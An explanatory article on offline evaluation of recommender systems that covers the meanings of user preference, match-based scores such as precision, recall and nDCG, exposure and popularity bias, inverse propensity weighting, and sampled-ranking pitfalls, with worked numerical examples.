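# Do automatic recommendation metrics track what users prefer?

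## What is a recommendation metric supposed to measure?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Netflix uses one to arrange its rows of films, Spotify to suggest songs and Amazon to suggest things to buy. To decide whether a new version of a recommender is better than the old one, companies and researchers use a metric, a number that should go up when the recommendations improve. Most published studies compute this number from records of what people chose in the past, without asking anyone about the new recommendations. How well such numbers track what people prefer is an open question, partly because "prefer" can mean more than one thing.

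Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give the textbook form of the task. Given a set of users and a set of items, a function f(u, i) assigns to each user u and item i a number for how useful the item would be to that user. The system recommends the item, or the N items, with the highest values. This formulation doesn't define "useful". GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, used ratings. It looked for people whose past ratings resembled a given reader's and recommended the articles those people had rated highly. This approach is called collaborative filtering, and it is still the dominant one.

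### Logs and held-out data

A recommender's main source of information about its users is an interaction log. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, define an interaction as any recorded event that links a user u to an item i. They write it as (u, i, τ), where τ records what the user did, when, and sometimes in what circumstances. One line of a film service's log might record that customer 4417 played *Casablanca* at 21:04 on a Friday. This play is an implicit signal. If the customer then gives the film four stars, the log gains an explicit signal, an opinion the customer chose to express. Implicit signals are plentiful because they require no effort from the customer, but they are indirect evidence, since people also play films they turn out to dislike. A missing line is even harder to interpret, because the customer may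 dislike the film or may never have heard of it.

To test a system on a log, the researcher hides part of the log. Suppose someone has watched ten films. The system receives eight of them as training data and suggests a list of films, while the researcher keeps the other two as held-out data. If the two hidden films appear in the list, that counts as a success. Real tests do this for thousands of users and commonly use 80% or more of the data for training. Careful researchers also set aside a third portion, the validation data, for tuning the system's settings, so that the held-out data plays no part in building the system.

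The split can be random or by date. A random split is simple, but it can put a person's later choices in the training data and earlier ones in the test data, which can't happen when a recommender is used in practice. Splitting by date is closer to the real task of predicting what comes next, but Castells and Jannach point out that information can still leak if each user has a different cut-off date. Other people's later records may show the system that a film became a hit, and its recommendation of that film may then count as a correct prediction for a user whose own training records end before the film existed.

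### Three ways to evaluate

A test on held-out data is an offline test. It needs no participants or running service, it takes only as long as the computation, and anyone with the same data can repeat it. People in a live test react to the recommendations they receive, whereas an offline test scores a list of recommendations against reactions that came before it, without showing the list to anyone.

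In a user study, researchers recruit participants, show them a prototype or a set of recommendation lists, and ask about satisfaction, trust or usefulness, which logs of plays and purchases don't record. Recruiting is slow and the samples are usually small. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), a review of tools that suggest articles to researchers, gives an average of about 18 participants for laboratory studies. People may also behave differently in a laboratory than at home, and a short session cannot show how they will feel about a service after a month.

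The third method is the A/B test, a live experiment in which a company randomly assigns some users to the current version of its system and others to a new one. Users do not know which version they have. The company then compares clicks, sales, hours of listening or the number of customers who stay. Large platforms run hundreds of these tests at the same time, but each one typically takes weeks and exposes paying customers to a version that may be worse. Most academic researchers cannot run one because they have no service with users. *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on their Algorithms* (2022) notes that live tests evaluate the experience a whole system provides, while offline tests evaluate only the algorithm inside it. The same ten films may do well on a clear page and badly on a cluttered one, so we should expect the two methods to disagree sometimes.

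Companies commonly use the methods in sequence. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the offline test as a first phase that eliminates weaker candidates before anyone spends money on participants or live traffic. This is sensible if the offline ranking is roughly right, but the company will not find out if it is wrong, because users never see the versions they would have liked that scored badly offline.

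Academic research often stops after the first step, offline evaluation. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on calibration, a technique that keeps the mix of recommendations close to the mix of a person's past choices. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70% romance. Of these papers, 88% used an offline evaluation, 8% ran user studies, and one (2%) reported a live experiment. More than a quarter did not explain how they split their data.

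Calibration is one small subfield, but counts from other areas look similar. In the review of article recommenders, 44 of 54 approaches had an offline evaluation and two had a live one. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023), which covers methods for reducing the tendency to recommend what is already popular, lists only four works with a user study, all from 2015 or earlier. Across the whole field, more than 70% of studies relied on offline evaluation, according to a 2023 count by Zangerle and Bauer that Mancino and colleagues cite.

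The few studies with people have found things that a log could not show. In one that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe, 40 Spotify users held listening sessions and picked recommended songs for their playlists. The algorithms differed in how strongly they favoured popular music. This measurably changed which songs the participants picked but made no significant difference to how satisfied they were with the recommendations, so whether the study found an effect depends on which of the two is measured.

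### What "preference" can mean

"What users prefer" can mean at least five things, including what they choose and how satisfied they are. Suppose a woman subscribes to a film service. On Sunday she adds a long documentary about a famine to her list, but on Friday night she is tired and *chooses* an action film instead. When she later watches the documentary, she *rates* it five stars and the action film three, because she thinks the documentary is the better work. Her *satisfaction afterwards* is higher for the action film, which left her cheerful, while the documentary left her miserable. If someone asked what she would *endorse on reflection*, she would say that she ought to watch fewer action films. What *benefits her over months* may be turning the service off and going to bed early on some evenings, rather than watching either film.

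There is good evidence that the films people choose in advance differ from the ones they want to watch when the time comes. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) used four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, covering 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers on the same plan. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. A separate group of 145 people scored films on how far each was a "should" film, with long-term value, or a "want" film, with immediate appeal. The same customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order if the first was more of a "should" film than the second.

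The second effect is small, with the chance of a reversal rising by 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. The date of return also only approximates the date of watching. Still, the pattern weakened as customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people were putting films off against their own intentions, since a sensible habit would not fade with practice. A recommender that learned from the lists of films people meant to watch would lean towards documentaries, and one that learned from what they watched first would lean towards action films, even though both would accurately reflect customers' choices.

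*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as a single, well-defined quantity that reflects a true degree of preference. A person's rating of a film depends on how the service words the question, their mood, which other items they compare it with, and how long ago they saw it. Satisfaction also depends on when and how one asks. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates a user's immediate satisfaction with a piece of content from their intention to come back for more of the same, and asks about the intention in its own survey question.

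Reflective endorsement is harder to infer from the log than any of these. Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences. They also use a film as their example, calling it a guilty pleasure when a person enjoys it but wishes that they did not. A record of the person's viewing looks the same whether or not the pleasure is guilty, so researchers have to learn about the meta-preference in some other way. The problem with long-term benefit is more practical, because it takes time to observe. In *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026), the full outcome may take several weeks to arrive, and the signals available sooner reflect it only imperfectly.

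Much of the research literature does not specify which of these it aims to measure. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) objects that the usual justification for recommenders conflates them by assuming that a system does people good by estimating and satisfying their preferences. It argues that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. When little is at stake, as in suggesting a film for tonight, an engineer does not seem to need a theory of welfare. If someone picks a comedy, laughs and has no regrets, they preferred it in every sense of the word. Problems arise when the meanings diverge and the system acts on the wrong one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guest has emptied it.

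### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that matters but is hard to measure. One example is the number of held-out films, those a researcher has hidden from the system, that the system correctly guesses. The hope is that a system that guesses well will also recommend well. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the standard practice is for accuracy metrics to treat what users do as the ground truth for how satisfied they are.

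The central question is when an easily computed score can stand in for one of the five things above. The answer can differ among the five: a score might predict what a user will choose tonight quite well but be useless for predicting who will be glad of the service in a year. For most purposes, the score only needs to rank systems in the same order as the thing it replaces, so that when system A scores higher than system B, users are also better off with A.

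*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) describes two separate ways that a metric computed from logged data can fail to measure what users prefer. The log may be too sparse and too biased to show even which of the available items people like. And even a perfect log, with everyone's reaction to every item, might miss the effects of the interface, the way recommendations shape later behaviour, and long-term satisfaction. Better data would help with the first problem but not the second.

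The best-known proxy metric in the field came from the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its rating predictions by 10%. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, contestants submitted predictions for 2.8 million held-out ratings, and Netflix's server computed the error. In *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company, Amatriain (2013) calls predicting ratings accurately a "proxy question", easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations.

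The Netflix Prize succeeded in spurring research. Within a year, one team had cut the error by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms, and Netflix put the two best of them into service. The winning entry two years later combined hundreds of models, but Netflix did not adopt it because the further gains in accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. Progress may have slowed near the end partly because people rate inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

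By that time the company had also moved from predicting ratings to ranking. A viewer sees only a short list, so it makes no difference to her whether the system predicts 2.1 stars or 2.4 for a film far down the catalogue, but RMSE counts that error as heavily as the same error for a film at the top. Amatriain describes the newer aim as raising the probability that a member chooses an item and enjoys it enough to come back, which combines three kinds of preference. Research has shifted too, and Castells and Jannach report that the focus is now on producing a ranked list of N items. In offline tests, researchers usually score such a list by how many of the user's held-out items it contains and how near the top they appear.

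## How are match-based scores computed, and what do they count?

A match-based score credits a system for each recommendation that matches a recorded reference. In the standard offline test, the reference is a user's held-out data, and a recommendation matches only if that exact item appears in the data. Researchers compute the score for each user and then average over users.

Suppose a viewer would like ten films that are not in her training data. She has watched two of them, which the researcher has held out. She has never come across the other eight, so the log contains nothing about them. System A recommends five films, with one of the held-out films in third place and four she would not like. System B recommends four of the eight films missing from the log, followed by one she would not like.

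### Five common scores

Write L for the system's top k recommendations, H for the set of held-out items, and |L ∩ H| for the number of items in both. In the example, k is 5 and |H| is 2. The overlap is 1 for System A and 0 for System B. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, define four of the common scores as follows:

- Hit rate@k = 1 if L contains at least one item from H, and 0 otherwise.
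- Precision@k = |L ∩ H| / k, the share of the recommendations that match.
- Recall@k = |L ∩ H| / |H|, the share of the held-out items that the system found.
- Reciprocal rank = 1 / (rank of the first match), or 0 if there is no match.

The fifth, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), takes account of the position of every match. It starts from a sum over the ranks r from 1 to k:

DCG@k = Σ m(r) / log₂(r + 1)

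Here m(r) is 1 if the item at rank r is in H and 0 otherwise. A match in first place is worth 1, in second place about 0.63, and in third place 0.5. Dividing a list's DCG by that of the best possible list gives a number between 0 and 1. The best possible list has all the held-out items at the top, or k of them if there are more than k. System A has a DCG of 0.5, and the best possible list has 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so System A's nDCG@5 is about 0.31. Some versions replace m(r) with a value based on the star rating, so a five-star film counts for more than a four-star one.

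The table shows what the two systems score against the log, and what they would score if the researcher knew about all ten films.

| Score | A, from the log | B, from the log | A, all ten films | B, all ten films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate@5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision@5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Recall@5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

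System A is ahead on every score computed from the log, but she would actually like 20% of System A's films and 80% of System B's.

Some of these scores cannot reach 1. With two held-out films, a list of five can have a precision of at most 0.4. With ten held-out films, the same list can have a recall of at most 0.5, so some researchers divide by k instead of |H| when k is smaller.

A metric's name does not reliably identify the formula a researcher used. Tamm and colleagues gave ten software libraries the same predictions and test data, and only precision and recall came out the same in every library. Most of the libraries that computed a hit rate got 0.475, but one got 1.15, which is impossible for a share of users. That library had computed the average number of matches per user instead. Values of nDCG ranged from 0.08 to 0.463, and the highest came from a library that left out the division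 by the ideal list's score. Tamm and colleagues also checked 15 papers that introduced recommendation models and could not be sure which metric definitions seven of them used.

### How far down the list does the user look?

Each formula fits a particular kind of user. The cut-off k reflects an assumption that users' attention fades after that rank, according to *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023). *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) models precision@k as a user who always continues to rank k and then stops. The order of those k items does not affect the score.

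Hit rate suits someone who needs one film for tonight and will look through all five titles to find it. Reciprocal rank suits someone who needs one film, reads from the top and stops at the first good one. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) points out that reciprocal rank depends only on the highest-ranked match. A list with one good film in first place therefore scores the same as a list with five good films. Recall suits a user who wants to find everything, such as a researcher collecting the literature on a disease.

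For nDCG, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* interprets the discount as uncertainty about where the user will stop. If we take the discount as the share of users who get that far, then everyone looks at the first film, 63% look at the second and half look at the third. Rank-biased precision has a simpler rule, in which the user moves on to the next item with a fixed probability p:

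RBP = (1 − p) Σ m(r) p^(r−1)

With p = 0.8, System A scores 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13. Expected reciprocal rank refines this further by making a user more likely to stop just after finding something good.

These models come from search engines, where people usually read a single list from top to bottom. They don't fit a film service well if its titles are in rows that scroll sideways. Even for a single list, the right k depends on what the person is doing, but most studies use the same k for everyone. A better model of browsing would weight the ranks differently, but System B would still score zero because it has no matches at any rank.

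### What counts as a success

All five scores count a recommended item as correct only if it exactly matches one of the user's recorded choices. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "rigid ID matching". A film the viewer has never seen counts as a failure whether she would love it or hate it.

Match-based scores can fall close to zero when the catalogue is large. In *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation*, Wilten, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2025) tested a standard algorithm on public library loans, using a dataset of 52,596 titles. The 100 test borrowers had about five held-out loans each. Precision@10 was 0.019, or roughly one match in every 50 recommendations, compared with 0.361 on a well-known set of film ratings. There were far more books that a borrower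 might have enjoyed but had not borrowed, so we can't conclude that the book recommendations were 19 times worse.

Online shopping has the same problem. *RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by giving them a shopping request and asking them to put together a set of products. The reference is a set of three to seven products that one customer bought or reviewed favorably within a week. With almost 63,000 musical products to choose from, the best model recovered 14.56% of the reference items. Some of the misses were presumably bad recommendations, but others may have been suitable alternatives, such as a good guitar tuner of a different brand. The paper acknowledges that such alternatives get no credit.

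Exact matching also gives credit for choices that the user would have made anyway. Our viewer found and watched the held-out film without help from System A. Its one good recommendation might have saved her some searching, but it would not have led her to a film she would otherwise have missed. System B would have offered her four such films.

The researcher also has to decide which records count as liking something. Tamm and colleagues discarded film ratings below 4.5 stars. Aouali and colleagues accepted Amazon reviews of four stars or more. Their H&M clothing data has no ratings, so they counted every purchase, which means a system gets credit for recommending a dress even if the buyer regretted buying it.

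Exact matching still has some value. A system that picks out two particular films from a catalogue of thousands has learned something about the viewer. The example above is also partly bad luck. If the log held a random two of her ten films, a list with four of the ten would contain 0.8 logged films on average, and a list with one would contain 0.2. System B would still score zero for one user in three, but over thousands of users it would have a much higher average score. The average is misleading when the recorded films differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, as they usually do, because people mostly choose from films they have come across.

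### Looser kinds of match

One response is to give credit for recommending something similar to the held-out item. Wilten and colleagues use the example of a borrower whose only held-out Harry Potter book is *Goblet of Fire*. If the system recommends *Deathly Hallows*, exact matching gives it zero, the same as for an Asian cookbook. They therefore compare the attributes of the two books:

similarity = (author + 2 × genre + subject + 2 × age group + medium + fiction) / 8

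Author, age group, medium and fiction each score 1 if the two books match and 0 if they don't. For genre and subject, the formula uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels the two books share divided by the number that appear on either. Each recommended book gets its similarity to the closest held-out book, which would be close to 1 for *Deathly Hallows*, and the final score is the average over the list.

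The trouble is that other books do well too. Two printed novels for adults get (2 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.5 even if they have no author, genre or subject in common. And because every recommendation can match the same held-out book, a list made up entirely of Harry Potter sequels would score very well on the strength of one loan. Wilten and colleagues found that their algorithm beat a random selection of books by a modest but clear margin. The margin may be modest partly because unrelated books start halfway up the scale. (For systems that hold a conversation, researchers also measure the overlap between the system's wording and a reference reply.)

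Embeddings allow a match without any shared labels. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to an item, often on the basis of its title and description. The aim is that similar items get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors for two bleak thrillers set in small towns might have a high cosine even if one is filed under crime and the other under drama.

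*DPE-Rec* (2026), which presents a system for completing playlists and outfits, reports a score of this kind next to an exact one. The exact score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The looser score pairs each recommended item with a different reference item, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine, so a list can't earn all its credit from a single reference item. On one set of outfits, a system called UniGRec had an F1 of 0.200 and another called DDBC had 0.138, so UniGRec recovered about 45% more of the exact garments. On the looser score they were almost level, at 0.529 and 0.526. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the outfits were about equally good or the looser score is too coarse to pick up a real difference. The test also measures similarity with the same item vectors that several of the systems use to make their recommendations.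 If the vectors wrongly place two garments close together, the same mistake can affect both the recommendation and its score.

Cosine scores also call for caution because, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, the cosine between two learned embeddings can be arbitrary. For example, a model might predict how much a viewer will like a film from the dot product of the viewer's and the film's vectors. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Dividing the second number in every film's vector by 10 and multiplying the second number in every viewer's vector by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the two films' vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.98.

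One common training objective doesn't determine which of these versions the model learns. Another gives a unique answer, but it may not match what people mean by "similar". The proof covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity directly.

Even a good similarity measure doesn't measure what someone wants. Aouali and colleagues point out that a person who asks for help becoming a guitarist needs a guitar, a tuner, a strap and some picks rather than several guitars.

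A language model can score recommendations without held-out items. Que and colleagues give the model a user's history and a candidate item, and ask it to infer the user's tastes, give a one-sentence reason, and answer 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. They then compute nDCG from these answers. Calculating recall would require the total number of items the user would like, which is unknown, so they divide by k instead. Their "recall" is what other researchers call precision. A judge with perfect knowledge of our viewer would correctly give System A 0.2 and System B 0.8.

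In practice, judges have to guess what a user would like. Language models tend to approve too many items, so Que and colleagues instruct theirs to reject every item unless the evidence for it is undeniable, which risks rejecting items the user would like. In one example, the model rejects a grey track jacket because the shopper's earlier choices were black, olive, green and navy. The reason is coherent, but plenty of people with a black jacket would like a grey one.

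Exact and semantic matching can also give different results for the same change. Aouali and colleagues ran a shopping agent on 1,960 requests, first with search tools based on text similarity and then with tools trained on customers' behaviour. The trained tools raised exact recovery from 8.05% to 11.61%. A language model rated the products' relevance to the request at an average of 0.872 and 0.864 out of 1, a difference small enough to be noise. It seems that both versions found relevant products, but the trained tools were better at finding the particular ones customers had chosen. A judge given only the product descriptions has little basis for telling the chosen products from other relevant ones.

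### Scores that involve no match

Some scores describe the recommendations without comparing them with the user's choices. Diversity is usually 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of items in the list. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations. Novelty has several definitions, and Wilten and colleagues use the share of recommended books that the library had added that year. They also measure serendipity, or pleasant surprise, by how little the recommended books resemble the borrower's last 200 loans, which doesn't show whether the surprise is pleasant.

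These scores can reveal problems that recall would miss, such as a system that shows everyone the same 50 films. But a random selection from the catalogue would do well on most of them. The scores can also rank the same systems differently. *DPE-Rec* spread its songs more evenly across different kinds of music than DDBC did, but recommended a smaller part of the catalogue. Wilten and colleagues filled a third of each row of 15 books with titles chosen to be unlike the rest, and the median similarity within a row fell by more than 18%. They note that tests with actual borrowers are needed to find out which version people prefer.

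## Why can logged data rank recommenders wrongly?

A match-based score can credit only choices that reached the log, and some choices are much more likely to get there than others. Suppose a viewer would enjoy two films equally. A film enters the log only if the service's current recommender shows it to her, she notices it, and she presses play. The recommender shows her the better-known film 90% of the time. She notices it 70% of those times and plays it 80% of the times she notices it, so the chance of a record is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5. It shows her the obscure film only 10% of the time, in a lower row where she notices it 60% of the time. Even if she is just as willing to play it, the chance of a record is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.05.

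Researchers often treat showing an item and the user noticing it as a single step called exposure. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models the probability of a click as the probability of exposure multiplied by the item's relevance to the user, so a missing click could be due to lack of exposure or low relevance.

### Gaps that favour popular items

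Ratings are "missing at random" if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what the rating would have been. According to *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), statistics computed from the recorded ratings alone are then correct. But the ratings missing from a recommender's log are not missing at random. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that people mostly watch and rate films they like, and that a system mostly shows people what it expects them to like.

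Popular items gain the most from exposure bias. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, note that some items have more records only because the system showed them to more people. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, found that 25 million film ratings were spread across films with a Gini index of 0.89, where 0 means every film has the same number of ratings and 1 means maximum inequality. The next recommender learns from this log and shows the popular films again, so the next log may be even more uneven. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) treats exposure bias as one iteration of this feedback loop.

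A new system therefore has an advantage if it resembles the one that produced the log. Suppose System X recommends two films that our viewer would like. The old system promoted both, so each has a 0.5 chance of appearing in the held-out data. System Y recommends four films she would like, but the old system rarely showed them, so each has a 0.05 chance. The expected number of matches is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for System X and 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for System Y. System Y gets a fifth of the score even though it recommends twice as many films she would like. Adding more users won't help, because it only brings the averages closer to 1.0 and 0.2.

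We can't tell from real logs how often this would change a study's conclusion, because nobody knows what the missing entries would have been. Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated users instead, so they knew every item each user liked. They generated a partial log from these preferences and tested two recommenders on it. One was an "oracle" that recommended only items the user liked, and the other gave everyone the most popular items. They tuned the simulation to resemble real datasets and ran each version 100 times.

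In the version that best fitted purchases on Steam, a video game store, the oracle beat the popularity list on recall in only 5% of runs, so a researcher relying on recall would almost always have chosen the popularity list over a perfect recommender. The oracle never won on reciprocal rank, but it won in 85% of runs on nDCG and in every run on precision.

Most of the other versions gave the right ranking. But when the simulated users' tastes were independent across items and popular films were more likely to enter the log, the oracle never won on the film data. When tastes were correlated, which fitted the film data better, it won nearly every time. Tian and Ekstrand found that even when the ranking was right, the size of the error differed between recommenders. Precision and reciprocal rank were generally too low, and they were further off for the oracle than for the popularity list. The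 error grows as a system gets better at finding good items that people haven't come across.

### Weighting each match

If we knew how likely each item was to enter the log, we could correct for it. A film with a 0.5 chance of being there appears half as often as it should, so each match on it should count double. A match on a film with a 0.05 chance should count 20 times. This method is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that an item the user likes gets recorded. The corrected score is

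Σ m(i) / p(i)

summed over the recommended items, where m(i) is 1 if item i is in the held-out data and 0 if not, and p(i) is its propensity. An item the user likes adds 1/p(i) with probability p(i), and nothing otherwise. On average it adds p(i) × 1/p(i) = 1, whatever the propensity. Items she doesn't like add nothing, as long as the log never counts them as liked. The expected score is therefore the number of recommended items she would like.

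The correction makes the score much noisier. If items enter the log independently, each one adds (1 − p) / p to the variance. The total is 2 × 1 = 2 for System X and 4 × 19 = 76 for System Y, so the standard deviations are about 1.4 and 8.7.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended films she would like | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that each is in the held-out data | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected matches | 1.0 | 0.2 |
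| Credit for each match after weighting | 2 | 20 |
| Expected score after weighting | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation for one user | 1.4 | 8.7 |

System Y has no matches and scores 0 for about four users in five, and it scores 20 for most of the rest. With 100 similar users, the standard deviation of the average score falls to 0.87 for System Y and 0.14 for the other system, and System Y will usually score higher. But each match on an item with a propensity of 0.001 counts 1,000 times, so a few such matches can decide the comparison.

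Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting method on film ratings, using a model to fill in the missing ratings so that they could check results against a complete table. They then hid 95% of the table, mostly low ratings, as in real logs. One set of predictions was perfect except that it gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films whose true rating was four. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because the one-star films were hardly ever visible. Weighting the visible ratings gave estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

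### Where the probabilities come from

In that test, Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had set them. A company also knows them if its system chooses what to show at random with known probabilities, as some advertising systems do. When users find and choose items for themselves, researchers have to estimate the propensities.

One way is to collect a small random sample of opinions. Yahoo's music service has a well-known dataset in which 15,400 users rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs picked at random. Bayes' rule then gives the propensity for each star rating:

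P(recorded | r stars) = P(r stars | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(r stars)

The random sample supplies the last term. Suppose that 5% of all possible ratings are in the log, and that five-star ratings make up 20% of the log but 10% of the sample. The propensity of a five-star rating is then 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.1. If one-star ratings make up 6% of the log and 30% of the sample, their propensity is 0.01.

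Most datasets have no random sample. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) argues that many correction methods need clean, unbiased data that is often impractical to get. The alternative is to predict the propensity from what the log contains, such as the user's age group or whether the service promoted the item. This assumes that nothing else affects both what people record and what they like. A friend's recommendation would break this assumption, because it makes someone more likely to watch a film, probably goes with liking it, and isn't recorded in the log. A cruder option is to use an item's popularity in place of its propensity, but this penalises films that are popular because they are good.

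Errors in the estimated propensities make the scores wrong. If a researcher estimates the propensity of System Y's films at 0.1 when it is really 0.05, each match counts as 10 instead of 20, and System Y's expected score falls from 4 to 2, level with System X. At an estimate of 0.15, it falls to 1.3, and System X, the worse system, ranks first again. Researchers sometimes overestimate small propensities on purpose to reduce noise. Treating every propensity below 0.1 as 0.1 would halve the standard deviation of System Y's score to 4.4, but it would also remove System Y's lead.

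Even so, rough propensity estimates can be better than none. Schnabel and colleagues made their estimates progressively worse, and the weighted scores were never less accurate than the unweighted ones. The test was favourable, because the chance of a rating being recorded depended only on its number of stars, as their estimation method assumed. They also used estimated propensities to train a model on the Yahoo data. Its mean squared error on the randomly picked songs was 0.989, compared with 1.891 for the same kind of model trained without weights.

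Weighting cannot correct for an item that had no chance of entering the log (a propensity of zero), since the item never produces a match to weight. Tian and Ekstrand regard this as the fundamental problem, because a recommender could often do the most good by suggesting items that users have never come across.

### Evaluating a whole policy

Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea to a recommendation policy, which is a rule that gives each item a probability of being shown to each user. It uses a log from an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Schnabel and colleagues compare this to estimating the effect of a new treatment plan from the records of patients who received different treatments.

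Suppose the old policy shows each visitor one film, choosing Film A 80% of the time and Film B 20% of the time. Over 1,000 visits, it shows Film A 800 times and gets 80 clicks, and shows Film B 200 times and gets 40 clicks, for an overall click rate of 12%. A new policy would reverse the probabilities. To estimate its click rate, we multiply each click by the new probability of showing that film divided by the old probability. Each click on Film A counts as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each click on Film B counts as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The total is 80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4 = 180, or a click rate of 18%. We can check the answer here because the films' own click rates, 10% for Film A and 20% for Film B, also give 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%.

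This is more reliable than guessing propensities from a list of plays, because the log also records when someone was shown a film and did not click. But the old policy must have chosen partly at random and recorded its probabilities. Tian and Ekstrand note that the method is difficult to apply to the datasets researchers commonly use. Its estimates also become very noisy when a policy shows a whole list. There are almost a quadrillion ways to pick and order five films out of 1,000, so the exact list a new policy would show may not occur even once in the log. Kasalický and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a related method worked only when the system recommended a single item.

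### Ranking against a random sample

The results also depend on choices researchers make that have nothing to do with the users, such as which items the system has to rank. Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many studies have the system rank only the held-out item and a random sample of, say, 99 others.

Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* shows how ranking held-out items against a random sample, rather than the full catalogue, can reverse a comparison. In its example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items for five users, with one held-out item per user. Recommender A puts the held-out item in 100th place for every user. Recommender C puts it in second place for one user and between 212th and 5,342nd for the others. On the full catalogue, recall@10 is 0 for A and 0.2 for C. Against 99 randomly sampled items, it is 1.0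 for A and about 0.57 for C. Only about 1% of the catalogue ranks above A's held-out items, so a sample of 99 contains about one higher-ranked item on average, which moves the held-out item from 100th place to roughly second.

Repeating the test with new samples doesn't fix this, because the error is in the average. Krichene and Rendle also compared real recommenders on film ratings and found that sampled scores would make the worst one look best. They recommend ranking the full catalogue. If that is impossible, a simple correction scales the sampled rank back up:

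estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1)(sampled rank − 1) / m

Here n is the size of the catalogue and m is the number of sampled items. With 99 samples from 10,000 items, second place in the sample becomes an estimated 102nd in the catalogue. This correction picks out the better recommender more often, but its scores are noisier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, describe a "blind spot" for short lists, where estimates can still be far off. This happens because an item whose true rank is 50th still comes first in about 61% of such samples. In *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), larger samples brought the ranking of models closer to the full-catalogue ranking.

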